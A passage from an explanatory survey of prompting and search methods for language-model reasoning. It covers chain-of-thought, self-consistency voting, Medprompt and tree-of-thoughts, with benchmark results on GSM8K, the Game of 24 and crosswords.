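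These newer results cannot establish what GPT-3 could do in 2020, because recent base models may have learned from large amounts of step-by-step mathematics, some of it written by other models. Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that the original GPT-3 gained little from chain-of-thought prompting in their preliminary tests. One proposed reason its successors gained more is that they were trained on computer code. A skill that prompting reveals in text-davinci-002 may have come from OpenAI's later training.

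### Telling the two apart

Several tests would help to show whether a method reveals a skill or supplies it.

The invalid examples contain wrong mathematics, so they could not have taught the model how to solve word problems, and the phrase "Let's think step by step" could not have either. In the last-letter test, by contrast, the prompt supplies the method, and the model only has to apply it to new names.

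Eight worked examples greatly raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith, but they slightly lowered the accuracy of the weaker 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. Since the prompt was the same, the difference must come from the models.

The most informative test would use a task that the model can't have met in training, such as calculations with a newly invented operation. If the model succeeds when given only a definition of the operation and a general phrase like "Let's think step by step", it already had a general ability to follow rules in sequence. If it succeeds only after seeing the full procedure worked out, the prompt supplied much of what it needed. Wang and colleagues similarly call for benchmarks on which models have less prior knowledge.

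Failure on such a test would still be hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues tried to write examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed despite their best efforts, but a third wrote examples that led the model to solve the task perfectly.

On word problems, the evidence indicates that the later GPT-3 models already knew how to break a problem into parts and carry out each part, because content-free phrases and invalid examples were enough to bring out this knowledge. But when they had to answer at once, they had nowhere to keep intermediate results. Writing out the steps lets them keep those results in their own output, which is possible whenever the model is allowed to write more than a single number.

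## Sampling many solutions and taking a vote

A model that writes out its steps can still get one wrong, and greedy decoding gives it only one attempt. In March 2022, two months after the chain-of-thought paper, Wang, Wei and colleagues published *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. (This Google team is different from the Wang and colleagues who tested invalid examples.) Their method, self-consistency, samples many solutions to each problem and returns the most common answer. It raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.1% to 78.0% with the same eight worked examples and no training.

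### The procedure

1. Put worked examples before the question, as in few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.
2. Sample N solutions at a temperature above zero.
3. Read off the final answer of each solution and discard the steps.
4. Return the most common answer.

If the N final answers are a₁ to a_N, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if solution i ended in the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a.

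Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1, the software draws tokens with the probabilities the model gives them, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Values in between favour likely tokens more than the model's own probabilities would. Wang and colleagues used 0.7 for the GPT-3 family, with N = 40. At that temperature, a token that the model rates twice as probable as another comes up about 2.7 times as often.

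In one GSM8K problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM calculated 60 − 20 = 40, which left out the second stop. One sampled solution calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Both solutions count as votes for 25 because the vote compares only final answers.

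The method needs no second model or training problems, unlike the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. It also needs no answer key, unlike pass@k.

Weighting votes by the probability the model assigns to each solution doesn't help. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 74.4% when all votes counted equally and 74.1% when they were weighted by length-adjusted probability. Without the length adjustment, it scored only 59.9%, presumably because longer solutions have lower total probabilities, so short ones dominated the vote.

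### When the vote is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the right one 60% of the time, and it answers five times. The majority vote is right if at least three of the five answers are right.

- All five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346

The total is 0.683, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. By the same calculation, voting lowers the accuracy of a model that is right 40% of the time to 32%. More samples increase both effects. With 41 samples, the first model reaches about 90% and the second falls to about 10%.

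Word problems have many possible wrong answers. If no two wrong answers match, two correct answers out of five are enough to win the vote. The table gives the chance that a vote of five is right, with ties broken at random.

| Right per sample | All wrong answers the same | All wrong answers different |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 93% |
| 40% | 32% | 71% |
| 20% | 6% | 34% |

Real questions fall between the two columns. If a model gives the right number 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong numbers, a vote of 40 samples is right almost every time. The correct answer only has to be the model's most common answer to that question, even if it falls short of a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a model that is right 30% of the time.

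The guide also wrongly says that accuracy always improves with more samples. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), which credits the finding to a 2024 paper by Chen and others, explains that accuracy can rise and then fall if some questions are harder than others. On a test of questions with two possible answers, where the model is right 80% of the time on one half and 45% on the other, a single sample scores 62.5% overall. Five samples score 67%, because the easier half improves quickly while the harder half gets worse slowly. With 101 samples the score drops to about 58%, and it keeps falling towards 50% as more are added.

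### Results on the GPT-3 family

Wang and colleagues tested two code-writing models from the GPT-3 family, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002. They reported no results for the original davinci, so the paper doesn't show what voting would have added in 2020. The table compares one greedy answer with a vote among 40 sampled answers, using worked examples in both cases.

| Test | 001, one answer | 001, vote | 002, one answer | 002, vote |
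|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6% | 23.4% | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| MultiArith | 59.5% | 82.7% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| SVAMP | 39.8% | 54.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ASDiv | 52.7% | 61.9% | 80.1% | 87.8% |
| AddSub | 57.2% | 67.8% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| AQuA | 18.9% | 25.6% | 39.8% | 52.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 46.6% | 54.9% | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| StrategyQA | 56.7% | 61.7% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| ARC science questions, easy | 63.1% | 72.1% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
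| ARC science questions, hard | 43.1% | 53.7% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| Last letters, four names | 7.8% | 10.0% | 70.4% | 73.4% |
| Coin flip, four people | 71.4% | 75.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

Voting raised scores on every test. Wei and colleagues had measured 63.1% for code-davinci-002 on GSM8K with the same examples, so set-up differences alone can shift a score by three points, but most of the gains are larger.

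The coin test shows that the simple arithmetic can greatly overestimate how much voting helps a real model. If code-davinci-001 had a 71.4% chance of answering each coin question correctly, a vote of 40 samples would get over 99% of them right. The actual vote got 75.9%. The model must be reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others, and voting can only fix questions where its answers vary between samples.

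PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, gained about as much as code-davinci-002 on GSM8K. With worked examples, its accuracy rose from 56.9%, as reported by Wei and colleagues, to 74.4% with 40 samples. With "Let's think step by step" and no examples, it rose from 43.0% to 70.1% according to Kojima and colleagues, and to 69.2% with 40 samples according to Wang and colleagues. Worked examples scored 14 points higher than the phrase before voting, but only four or five points higher after it. Much of the original gap was therefore due to less consistent answers with the phrase. On MultiArith, voting raised accuracy with the phrase from 66.1% to 89.0%.

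Voting also compensated for flawed examples in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the examples' reasoning steps with random ones, LaMDA's greedy score on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but a vote over 40 sampled solutions with the same flawed examples scored 23.4%. Other ways of getting varied answers helped much less. Shuffling the order of the examples 40 times and voting on the greedy answers gave LaMDA 19.2%, against 27.7% for 40 sampled solutions. A vote among PaLM, LaMDA and code-davinci-001 scored 33.3%, below the 56.5% that PaLM got alone, because the weaker models outvoted it.

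On some tests where writing out steps lowered PaLM's score, adding a vote raised it above the score without steps. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% without steps, 79.1% with them and 86.3% with steps and voting. On the first round of ANLI, a similar test, the scores were 69.1%, 68.8% and 78.5%. A tester who compared only the first two scores would have concluded that chain-of-thought prompting did not help with this kind of question.

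### Cost and diminishing returns

Answering one school problem with forty solutions of about 100 tokens each takes about 4,000 tokens, or some 2,800 words. The samples don't depend on one another, so the software can generate them in parallel and the user need not wait longer, but the computing bill grows in proportion to the number of samples.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, so Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10. Their curves by number of samples cover LaMDA and PaLM. For the GPT-3 family, *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for text-davinci-003, a successor to text-davinci-002, using the examples of Wei and colleagues.

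| Solutions per question | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 56.1% | 44.0% | 81.0% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 49.2% | 81.6% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 65.5% | 49.2% | 83.0% | 96.5% |
| 20 | 68.0% | 55.1% | 83.3% | 96.5% |
| 40 | 67.3% | 53.1% | 82.9% | 96.5% |

On GSM8K, taking five samples raised the score by 7 points, and taking 20 raised it by 12. Going from 20 to 40 samples lowered three of the four scores slightly, but this is probably noise, since the drop on AQuA was five questions.

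When Zheng and colleagues used a prompt whose examples had more steps, a method known as Complex CoT, text-davinci-003 scored 67.0% on GSM8K with a single greedy answer. This was about the same score as a vote over 40 answers with the ordinary examples, and it took much less computation. Combining the longer examples with a 40-answer vote raised the score to 78.1%.

### What GPT-4's developers had already used

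By the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023, its developers knew about chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a GSM8K score of 92.0%, obtained with five step-by-step examples in the prompt. OpenAI had also included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's training data, which may have raised the score.

Only GSM8K has a chain-of-thought label in the report's results table. For the multiple-choice test MMLU, OpenAI used five ordinary examples, asked for the letter of the answer, and reported a score of 86.4%.

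The same table lists GPT-3.5 at 57.1% on GSM8K with five examples and doesn't mention reasoning steps, but the prompt almost certainly included them. Zheng and colleagues measured text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, at 15.9% with standard prompting and 56.1% with steps. The jump from 57.1% to 92.0% is therefore probably due to a difference between the models, not the prompt.

### Hints, examples and votes on GPT-4

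Zheng and colleagues report in their abstract that progressive-hint prompting, which involves no voting, raised GPT-4's score on GSM8K from 92% to 95.5%. The method asks the question once, then asks it again with the first answer added as a hint ("The answer is near to 6"), and continues until two answers in a row are the same. The paper is sometimes cited for the claim that repeated attempts raised GPT-4's scores, but all its GPT-4 results use greedy decoding.

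The hints account for only 0.6 of the 3.5 points gained over OpenAI's published GSM8K score of 92%, or about eight problems. With Complex CoT and no hints, the team's own run of GPT-4 scored 94.9%. On the competition problems in MATH, GPT-4 had an earlier published score of 42.5% with chain-of-thought prompting. Complex CoT scored 50.4%, and the hints raised this to 53.9%. The hints took an average of only about two calls per GSM8K problem and three per MATH problem.

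The team also combined hints with voting on text-davinci-003 and reported that this cut the number of model calls needed for self-consistency by 46%. Ten samples with hints took about 21.5 calls and scored 78.2% on GSM8K, while 40 samples without hints scored 78.1%. But 20 samples without hints had already scored 77.7%, so most of the saving comes from leaving out the last 20 samples, which added only 0.4 points.

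A clearer measurement of voting on GPT-4 comes from medicine. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Microsoft, November 2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues changed only the model's prompting. Their main test was MedQA, 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 had scored 81.4% with five fixed examples, and it scored 90.2% with the team's method, Medprompt. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned partly on these medical benchmarks, had scored 86.5%, so the change in prompting moved GPT-4 from five points below a specialist model to nearly four points above it.

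Medprompt has three parts:

- **Similar examples.** For each test question, the software picks the five most similar questions from the training set.
- **Steps written by the model.** GPT-4 writes a worked solution for each training question in advance. The software keeps those with the right answer and discards the rest.
- **Voting with shuffled options.** GPT-4 answers each test question five times with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

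Nori and colleagues added the techniques one at a time. The written steps raised the score by 3.4 points, and few-shot examples and voting raised it by 2.2 points each. Voting therefore accounts for about a quarter of the improvement over the 81.4%. They note that these figures are approximate because the techniques overlap and each one's share depends on the order of testing.

Even the 2.2-point gain reflects more than repeated sampling. GPT-4 tends to favour certain positions in a list of options, regardless of content, and shuffling spreads this bias over all the options. Five votes with the options in a fixed order might have gained less.

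With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 also scored higher when the examples used solutions it had written itself (86.9%) than when they used the ones clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%). Nori and colleagues suggest that the model's longer and more detailed steps may suit it better.

To check that they had not fitted the method to the test questions, the team set aside 20% of the questions in each of nine medical datasets until the end. The average score was 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest. Taking five votes per question also required far fewer model calls than Med-PaLM 2, which had used up to 44 per question. Increasing the votes from 5 to 11 and the examples from 5 to 20 added only 0.4 points, or about five more correct answers.

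Voting could add little on GSM8K, since GPT-4 with good examples already solved about 95% of the problems. It may help more on harder problems. *Benchmarking GPT-4 on Algorithmic Problems* (2024) combined voting with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting and reported that it helped, even with five samples per problem, which the researchers chose to save on API fees.

### Answers that are hard to count

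Voting requires the software to recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and letters, but two essays, proofs or programs are almost never identical, so each would get one vote. Voting also fails when a question has many correct answers, as in the Game of 24, a number puzzle on which GPT-4 needed a search method instead.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) tested voting on whole proofs. The researchers sampled 40 proofs for each of 100 problems and translated every proof into logical formulas. They grouped the proofs whose formulas matched and chose the group with the highest total score, based on the model's probabilities. The share of valid proofs was 0.56, not significantly different from the 0.545 with greedy decoding. The researchers examined some of the failures and found that the model had given the wrong proof a higher probability than the right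 one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could work for free text with a good test of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Nori and colleagues propose choosing the answer closest in meaning to all the others, or showing the model all of its answers and having it pick one. They did not test either idea.

### Repeated sampling in 2026

Newer models often have a reasoning mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with this mode on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. On questions with unlimited possible answers, the models gave 43% to 65% as many different answers as with reasoning off.

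This weakens the condition that made voting work so well in 2022, when the vote could pick the right answer even if the model was usually wrong, because its wrong answers were scattered. A plausible explanation is that the longer reasoning removes careless slips, which vary between attempts, but not misunderstandings, which recur, so voting has fewer errors to fix.

It also makes agreement a worse guide to whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues had found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was closely related to accuracy on GSM8K, so a user could treat a split vote as a warning. But a reasoning model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Althoubi also tested weighting votes by various signs of confidence, in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. None beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. One such sign, the probability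 the model gave to its answer, could indicate a correct answer with reasoning off and an error with it on.

Voting can make small models less accurate on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote of 64 samples with a single sample on hard science problems and found that voting lowered the expected accuracy on most of them. The model's most likely answer to those problems was wrong, and taking more samples made that answer more likely to win the vote. The researchers tried to identify such problems in advance from a few samples, using either how much the answers agreed or how uncertain the model was about each token, but neither signal worked.

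When the most common answer is wrong, the correct one may still be among the samples. That would be enough for pass@k, but a vote also depends on how the wrong answers split, as *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses three open reasoning models on competition mathematics to study ways of recovering the correct answer in such cases: further reasoning, running programs or consulting a different model. It counts rescues, where the new method corrects a wrong majority answer, separately from regressions, where it replaces a right one with a wrong one. A small overall gain can result from many rescues and nearly as many regressions.

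## Searching over partial solutions with GPT-4

A vote can only pick from finished answers, and on some problems a model rarely finishes a correct one, because its first step is wrong and it never goes back. About two months after GPT-4 came out, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a small program that has the model propose several next steps, rate them, and continue only from the promising ones. On 100 hard Game of 24 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with step-by-step prompting and 74% with the search, using the same parameters in both cases.

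### How the search works

The program works on partial solutions, which Yao and colleagues call states. To set it up for a problem, a researcher makes four choices.

One choice in this kind of search is how to split a solution into steps, or "thoughts". A thought can be an equation, a word in a crossword or a plan for a piece of writing. It has to be small enough for the model to come up with several good, varied options, but big enough for the model to judge whether it helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to write several times.

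The program can get candidates for the next step in two ways. For open-ended steps, such as a writing plan, it can send the same prompt several times and use each reply as a candidate. When there are only a few sensible options, independent samples would often repeat one another, so the program asks for a list of different next steps in a single reply.

The researcher also decides how the model judges the partial solutions. The model can rate each one separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to lead to a full solution. Alternatively, it can compare several and vote for the best, which is easier when quality is hard to put into a number.

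The last choice is the order of the search. Breadth-first search moves all the surviving states forward together, one step at a time:

```
Input: problem x, number of steps T,
       candidates per state k, beam width b

kept = [x]
for step = 1 to T:
    candidates = []
    for each state s in kept:
        ask the model for up to k next steps after s
        add each (s + next step) to candidates
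    ask the model to rate every candidate
    kept = the b candidates with the highest ratings
return the answer that the model writes
       from the highest-rated state in kept
```

This is close to the beam search that Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3's free-text answers, but it compares whole steps rather than tokens and ranks them by the model's written judgments rather than by their probability.

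Depth-first search follows the most promising candidate as far as it can. If the model rates a state as hopeless, the program drops that branch (pruning) and returns to the previous state to try the next candidate (backtracking). The search limits the total number of steps instead of using a beam.

### The puzzle 4 9 10 13

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. One solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

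Each step of the search combines two of the numbers and writes down what is left, so a puzzle takes three steps. This puzzle has 30 possible first steps, because there are six pairs of numbers and each pair has a sum, a difference (the larger minus the smaller), a product and two quotients. Only four of the 30 can still lead to 24. The table shows these four and a few of the others, worked out by hand.

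| First step | Numbers left | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes: 13 − 9 = 4, then 4 × 6 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes: 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | yes: 9 − 3 = 6, then 4 × 6 |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | yes: 19 − 13 = 6, then 4 × 6 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no |
| 4 + 10 = 14 | 9, 13, 14 | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | no |
| 10 × 13 = 130 | 4, 9, 130 | no |

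With a beam of 5 and perfect ratings, the program would keep the four good first steps and one bad one. The ratings don't have to be perfect, though, because one good state is enough to continue from. From 6, 9 and 13, the model can propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6. The third step multiplies them, and the model then combines the three equations into one expression.

A model that answers from left to right has to commit much earlier. With step-by-step prompting, it writes its first equation right after the question, before trying anything out. If that equation starts "4 + 9", the attempt has already failed, because none of the five ways of combining 4 and 9 can lead to 24. The written steps still serve as working memory, but every later step has to use a result that makes 24 unreachable.

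Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's step-by-step samples had failed after the first equation. Only 4% of samples were correct in the end, so about nine in ten of those that got past the first step must have gone wrong later.

### Results on the Game of 24

The puzzles came from 4nums.com, which ranks 1,362 of them by how long people take to solve them. Yao and colleagues used numbers 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard. The prompts for direct and step-by-step answers each contained five solved examples, and the step-by-step examples showed the three intermediate equations. For the search, GPT-4 rated each candidate three times.

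| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Step by step | 4.0% |
| Vote over 100 step-by-step answers | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, then up to ten attempts to correct it | 27% |
| 100 direct answers, at least one right | 33% |
| 100 step-by-step answers, at least one right | 49% |
| Search, beam of 1 | 45% |
| Search, beam of 5 | 74% |

Step-by-step prompting did slightly worse than asking for the answer directly, the opposite of its effect on GSM8K.

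The 100 step-by-step samples included a correct answer for 49 of the puzzles, but voting selected it for only 9, because correct answers were rare and different correct expressions split the vote. Since a proposed expression can be checked with a calculator, taking 100 samples and keeping one that works is a practical method for this puzzle. The 49% is therefore a fairer baseline for the search than the usually quoted 4%.

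The attempts to correct a direct answer also had outside help, because the program told GPT-4 whenever its expression was wrong.

Even with a beam of 1, which keeps only the best-rated state at each step, the search solved 45%. More than half of the gain over step-by-step prompting thus comes from proposing and rating steps, and the rest comes from keeping more than one state at each step. The test set is small, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points.

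The older GPT-3.5 gained much less from the search. It solved 6% of the puzzles directly, 3% step by step and 19% with the search. Yao and colleagues then used one model to propose steps and the other to rate them. The search solved 64% with GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 rating, and 31% with the roles reversed, so on this puzzle proposing good steps matters more than recognising them.

### Creative writing

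The writing task gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. The sentences were unrelated, so it was hard to make the passage coherent. The search had two levels. GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted five times on which was best, then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again.

The task has no right answer to check against, so Yao and colleagues measured coherence in two ways on 100 sets of sentences. GPT-4 scored each passage from 1 to 10 five times, and they averaged the scores. Some of the paper's authors also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each one.

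| Method | Average score from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Direct | 6.19 |
| Plan first, then write | 6.93 |
| Search | 7.56 |
| Direct, then rounds of revision | 7.67 |
| Search, then rounds of revision | 7.91 |

The human judges preferred the search's passage in 41 pairs and the one written from a single plan in 21, and found the other 38 about equally coherent. A split of 41 to 21 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the judges were on the team that invented the method, and blinding them only partly reduces the risk of bias. A weakness of GPT-4's scores is that it was grading its own output.

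A much simpler method, in which GPT-4 revised a direct answer up to five times, scored 7.67 here, slightly above the search on its own.

### Mini crosswords

The crosswords have five rows and five columns, each with one clue. Yao and colleagues took 156 of them from a puzzle website and tested on 20. They counted correct letters (25 per puzzle), correct words (10 per puzzle) and fully solved puzzles.

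Depth-first search suits this task because a solution can take up to ten steps, one for each word. At each state the program turned the words already on the board into letter patterns for the remaining clues. GPT-4 then suggested which word to fill in next and rated its confidence. It also judged whether each remaining clue could still have an answer. For the clue "To heap", no word fits the pattern "tm_s_", so the program abandoned that state and backtracked. The search stopped after 100 steps and returned the fullest board it had reached.

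| Method | Letters | Words | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Step by step | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Search, best board picked with the answer key | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The 20% in the last column is four puzzles out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. The letter and word scores are based on more data, so they are more reliable evidence of the gain.

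The ablations suggest that backtracking matters most. Without it, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 20%, not far above the scores without any search. Pruning helped overall, but it sometimes removed correct answers because GPT-4 didn't know the words, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum". Without pruning, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, including three that the normal search had failed to solve, but it returned only one of the four as its answer. Using the answer key to pick the best result showed that the normal search had also found more solutions than it returned, seven compared with four.

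### What the search cost

Yao and colleagues give the average number of tokens and the price per Game of 24 puzzle.

| Method | Tokens written | Prompt tokens | Cost | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | 33% |
| 100 step-by-step answers | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | 49% |
| Search, beam of 5 | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | 74% |

GPT-4 wrote slightly fewer tokens in the search than in 100 step-by-step samples, but the search solved 50% more puzzles. This is the paper's best evidence that the search does more than give GPT-4 extra attempts.

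The comparison is less favourable on cost, and one of the figures looks wrong. OpenAI then charged 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens and 6 cents per thousand tokens written. These prices reproduce the stated costs of the other two methods, but they give 37 cents for the search, half the stated amount. A prompt count of about 14,000 would give the stated total, so "1.4k" is probably a misplaced decimal point. A higher count would also fit the method, since the program sends a new prompt every time it asks for steps or ratings.

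The search cost about 1.6 times as much per puzzle as 100 step-by-step samples. Per puzzle solved, it cost $1.00, compared with $0.96 for the step-by-step samples and $0.39 for the direct ones. Direct guesses and a calculator were the cheapest way to solve the easy puzzles, but they left two-thirds of the set unsolved.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that the method needs a lot of computation at run time because it explores possible steps systematically. Other researchers soon tried to reduce this computation. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) put examples of a written-out search into the prompt so that the model could search within its own reply, and reports using fewer tokens than tree of thoughts. A typical error was to keep searching after finding the solution. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% on the Game of 24 for a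 leaner search with 15,300 tokens per puzzle, taking the better of two runs.

### The same idea with Sudoku

Long (2023), in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, arrived at nearly the same idea and the same name in the same month. Long's program asks the model to fill in a few cells of a Sudoku and stores each board. It goes back to an earlier board if the new one breaks the rules or if more than five continuations have failed.

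The two methods differ mainly in how they evaluate partial solutions. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024) points out that Yao and colleagues have the model rate its own states, while Long uses a separate checker. For Sudoku, the checker is ordinary code that applies the rules, so it never misjudges whether a board is legal.

Long used GPT-3.5-turbo on small puzzles in which every row and column has to contain each digit once.

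| Puzzle size | Search | Best prompt with step-by-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 × 4 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 5 × 5 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With ten puzzles per size, a difference of three or four puzzles is suggestive at best. The search could also use up to 100 rounds of conversation per puzzle, and Long did not test the other prompts with 100 attempts and the same checker. Long notes another limitation, that the program can detect an illegal board but not a legal one that has become impossible to complete.

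### How much the researchers supplied

Tree of thoughts needed a new design for each task, whereas "Let's think step by step" worked unchanged on twelve different sets of questions. For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues divided each solution into three steps, had the model keep a list of the remaining numbers, and wrote a rating prompt that encourages it to rule out numbers that are obviously too big or too small. For the crosswords, their code translated the board into letter patterns, which is hard for language models because they process tokens rather than letters. They also prevented the model from changing words it had already filled in, to keep the search manageable.

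The 74% is a score for GPT-4 together with a design made for one puzzle. A person who can structure a problem this well has already solved part of it. GPT-4 still had to find the steps, though, and the same help did much less for GPT-3.5.

Yao and colleagues also tried a generic version, with no examples or task-specific design, on 100 questions each from GSM8K and StrategyQA. GPT-4 proposed five strategies, voted on them, wrote five solutions and voted again. It scored 90% on GSM8K, compared with 86% for ordinary step-by-step prompting, and 83% on StrategyQA, compared with 82%. With only 100 questions each, these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. School word problems don't require much trial and error, so searching could add little.

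The Game of 24 also suits search unusually well. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) measured the puzzles' structure with a tool from classical planning, the branch of AI that deals with finding sequences of actions. It found that they have a low "width", meaning roughly that a solver has to keep track of only one or two things at once, and that a search can safely discard 88.2% of the states on average. Big gains on such a puzzle don't guarantee similar gains on problems where bad steps are harder to spot.

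### Replications with open models

In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the Game of 24 experiment with openly available models. The models failed to understand the task from the original prompts, so the team adjusted the prompts. The table shows how often Meta's Llama 3 models reached a correct answer.

| Model proposing the steps | Direct | Step by step | Search, 8B model rating | Search, 70B model rating |
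|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 3.5% | 10.4% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

The search more than tripled the larger model's step-by-step score, but the result was less than half of GPT-4's. The smaller model gained nothing, just as small models had gained nothing from chain-of-thought prompting. Some of its errors came in the last step, when it had to merge three equations into one expression and often copied an example from the prompt instead.

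The choice of rating model hardly mattered, as long as it wasn't too weak. With a 2-billion-parameter model rating its steps, the 70-billion-parameter model fell back to 10.8%, about the same as without any search. Chen and colleagues also replaced one half of the system with a program whose accuracy they could set. Larger models proposed better steps, which made a big difference, while the three sizes of model were almost equally good at rating. An earlier study by a different team, led by Ziru Chen, had emphasized rating and concluded that tree search needs a rater with at least 90% accuracy to beat simpler methods. That study used only one model to propose steps.

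On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about working out who is lying, the 70-billion-parameter model improved only from 40% to 52%. Each step of the puzzle has few options, so ordinary step-by-step prompting already did fairly well.

### Can GPT-4 judge its own answers?

The sharpest criticism is of using the model as a judge. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the same 100 puzzles, but had it write complete answers, criticise them and try again, for up to 15 rounds.

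| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5% |
| GPT-4 criticises and corrects itself | 3% |
| A program says right or wrong | 36% |
| A program also gives the value of the expression | 38% |
| 15 fresh answers, a program picks a right one | 28% |
| 25 fresh answers, a program picks a right one | 42% |
| Vote over 15 answers | 6% |

Self-criticism, if anything, lowered the score, while an exact checker raised it a lot. The content of the checker's feedback made little difference, and the model did at least as well when it got more fresh attempts instead.

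GPT-4 judged 87% of proposed expressions correctly, but it accepted 10.4% of the wrong ones and rejected 20.7% of the right ones. At these error rates, most of the answers it accepts would be wrong when right answers are rare. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are right, it would accept about 40 of them along with about 99 wrong ones. Sometimes GPT-4 calculated that an expression equals 24 and still marked it as incorrect.

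These results are compatible with the 74%, because the search needs only a rough ranking of partial solutions from its judge and can still succeed after dropping a good state if another stays in the beam. Judging is also easy when only two numbers are left, though the ratings can be badly wrong with three. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025) shows a model giving the numbers 6, 9 and 10 the highest possible score, although they can't make 24.

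Stechly and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the baselines. With 25 direct answers per puzzle, GPT-4 solved 42% of the puzzles in their experiment, but it solved only 33% of the same puzzles with 100 direct answers in Yao and colleagues' experiment. The prompt, the version of the model or some other detail must explain the difference. Nobody has shown what share GPT-4 would solve by guessing 100 times with Stechly and colleagues' set-up, so the gap between searching and guessing may well be smaller than 74% against 49%.

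### Having the model write the search instead

A computer can solve the Game of 24 without a language model. There are 24 ways to order the four numbers, 64 ways to choose the three operations and five ways to place the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions. An ordinary program checks them all almost instantly.

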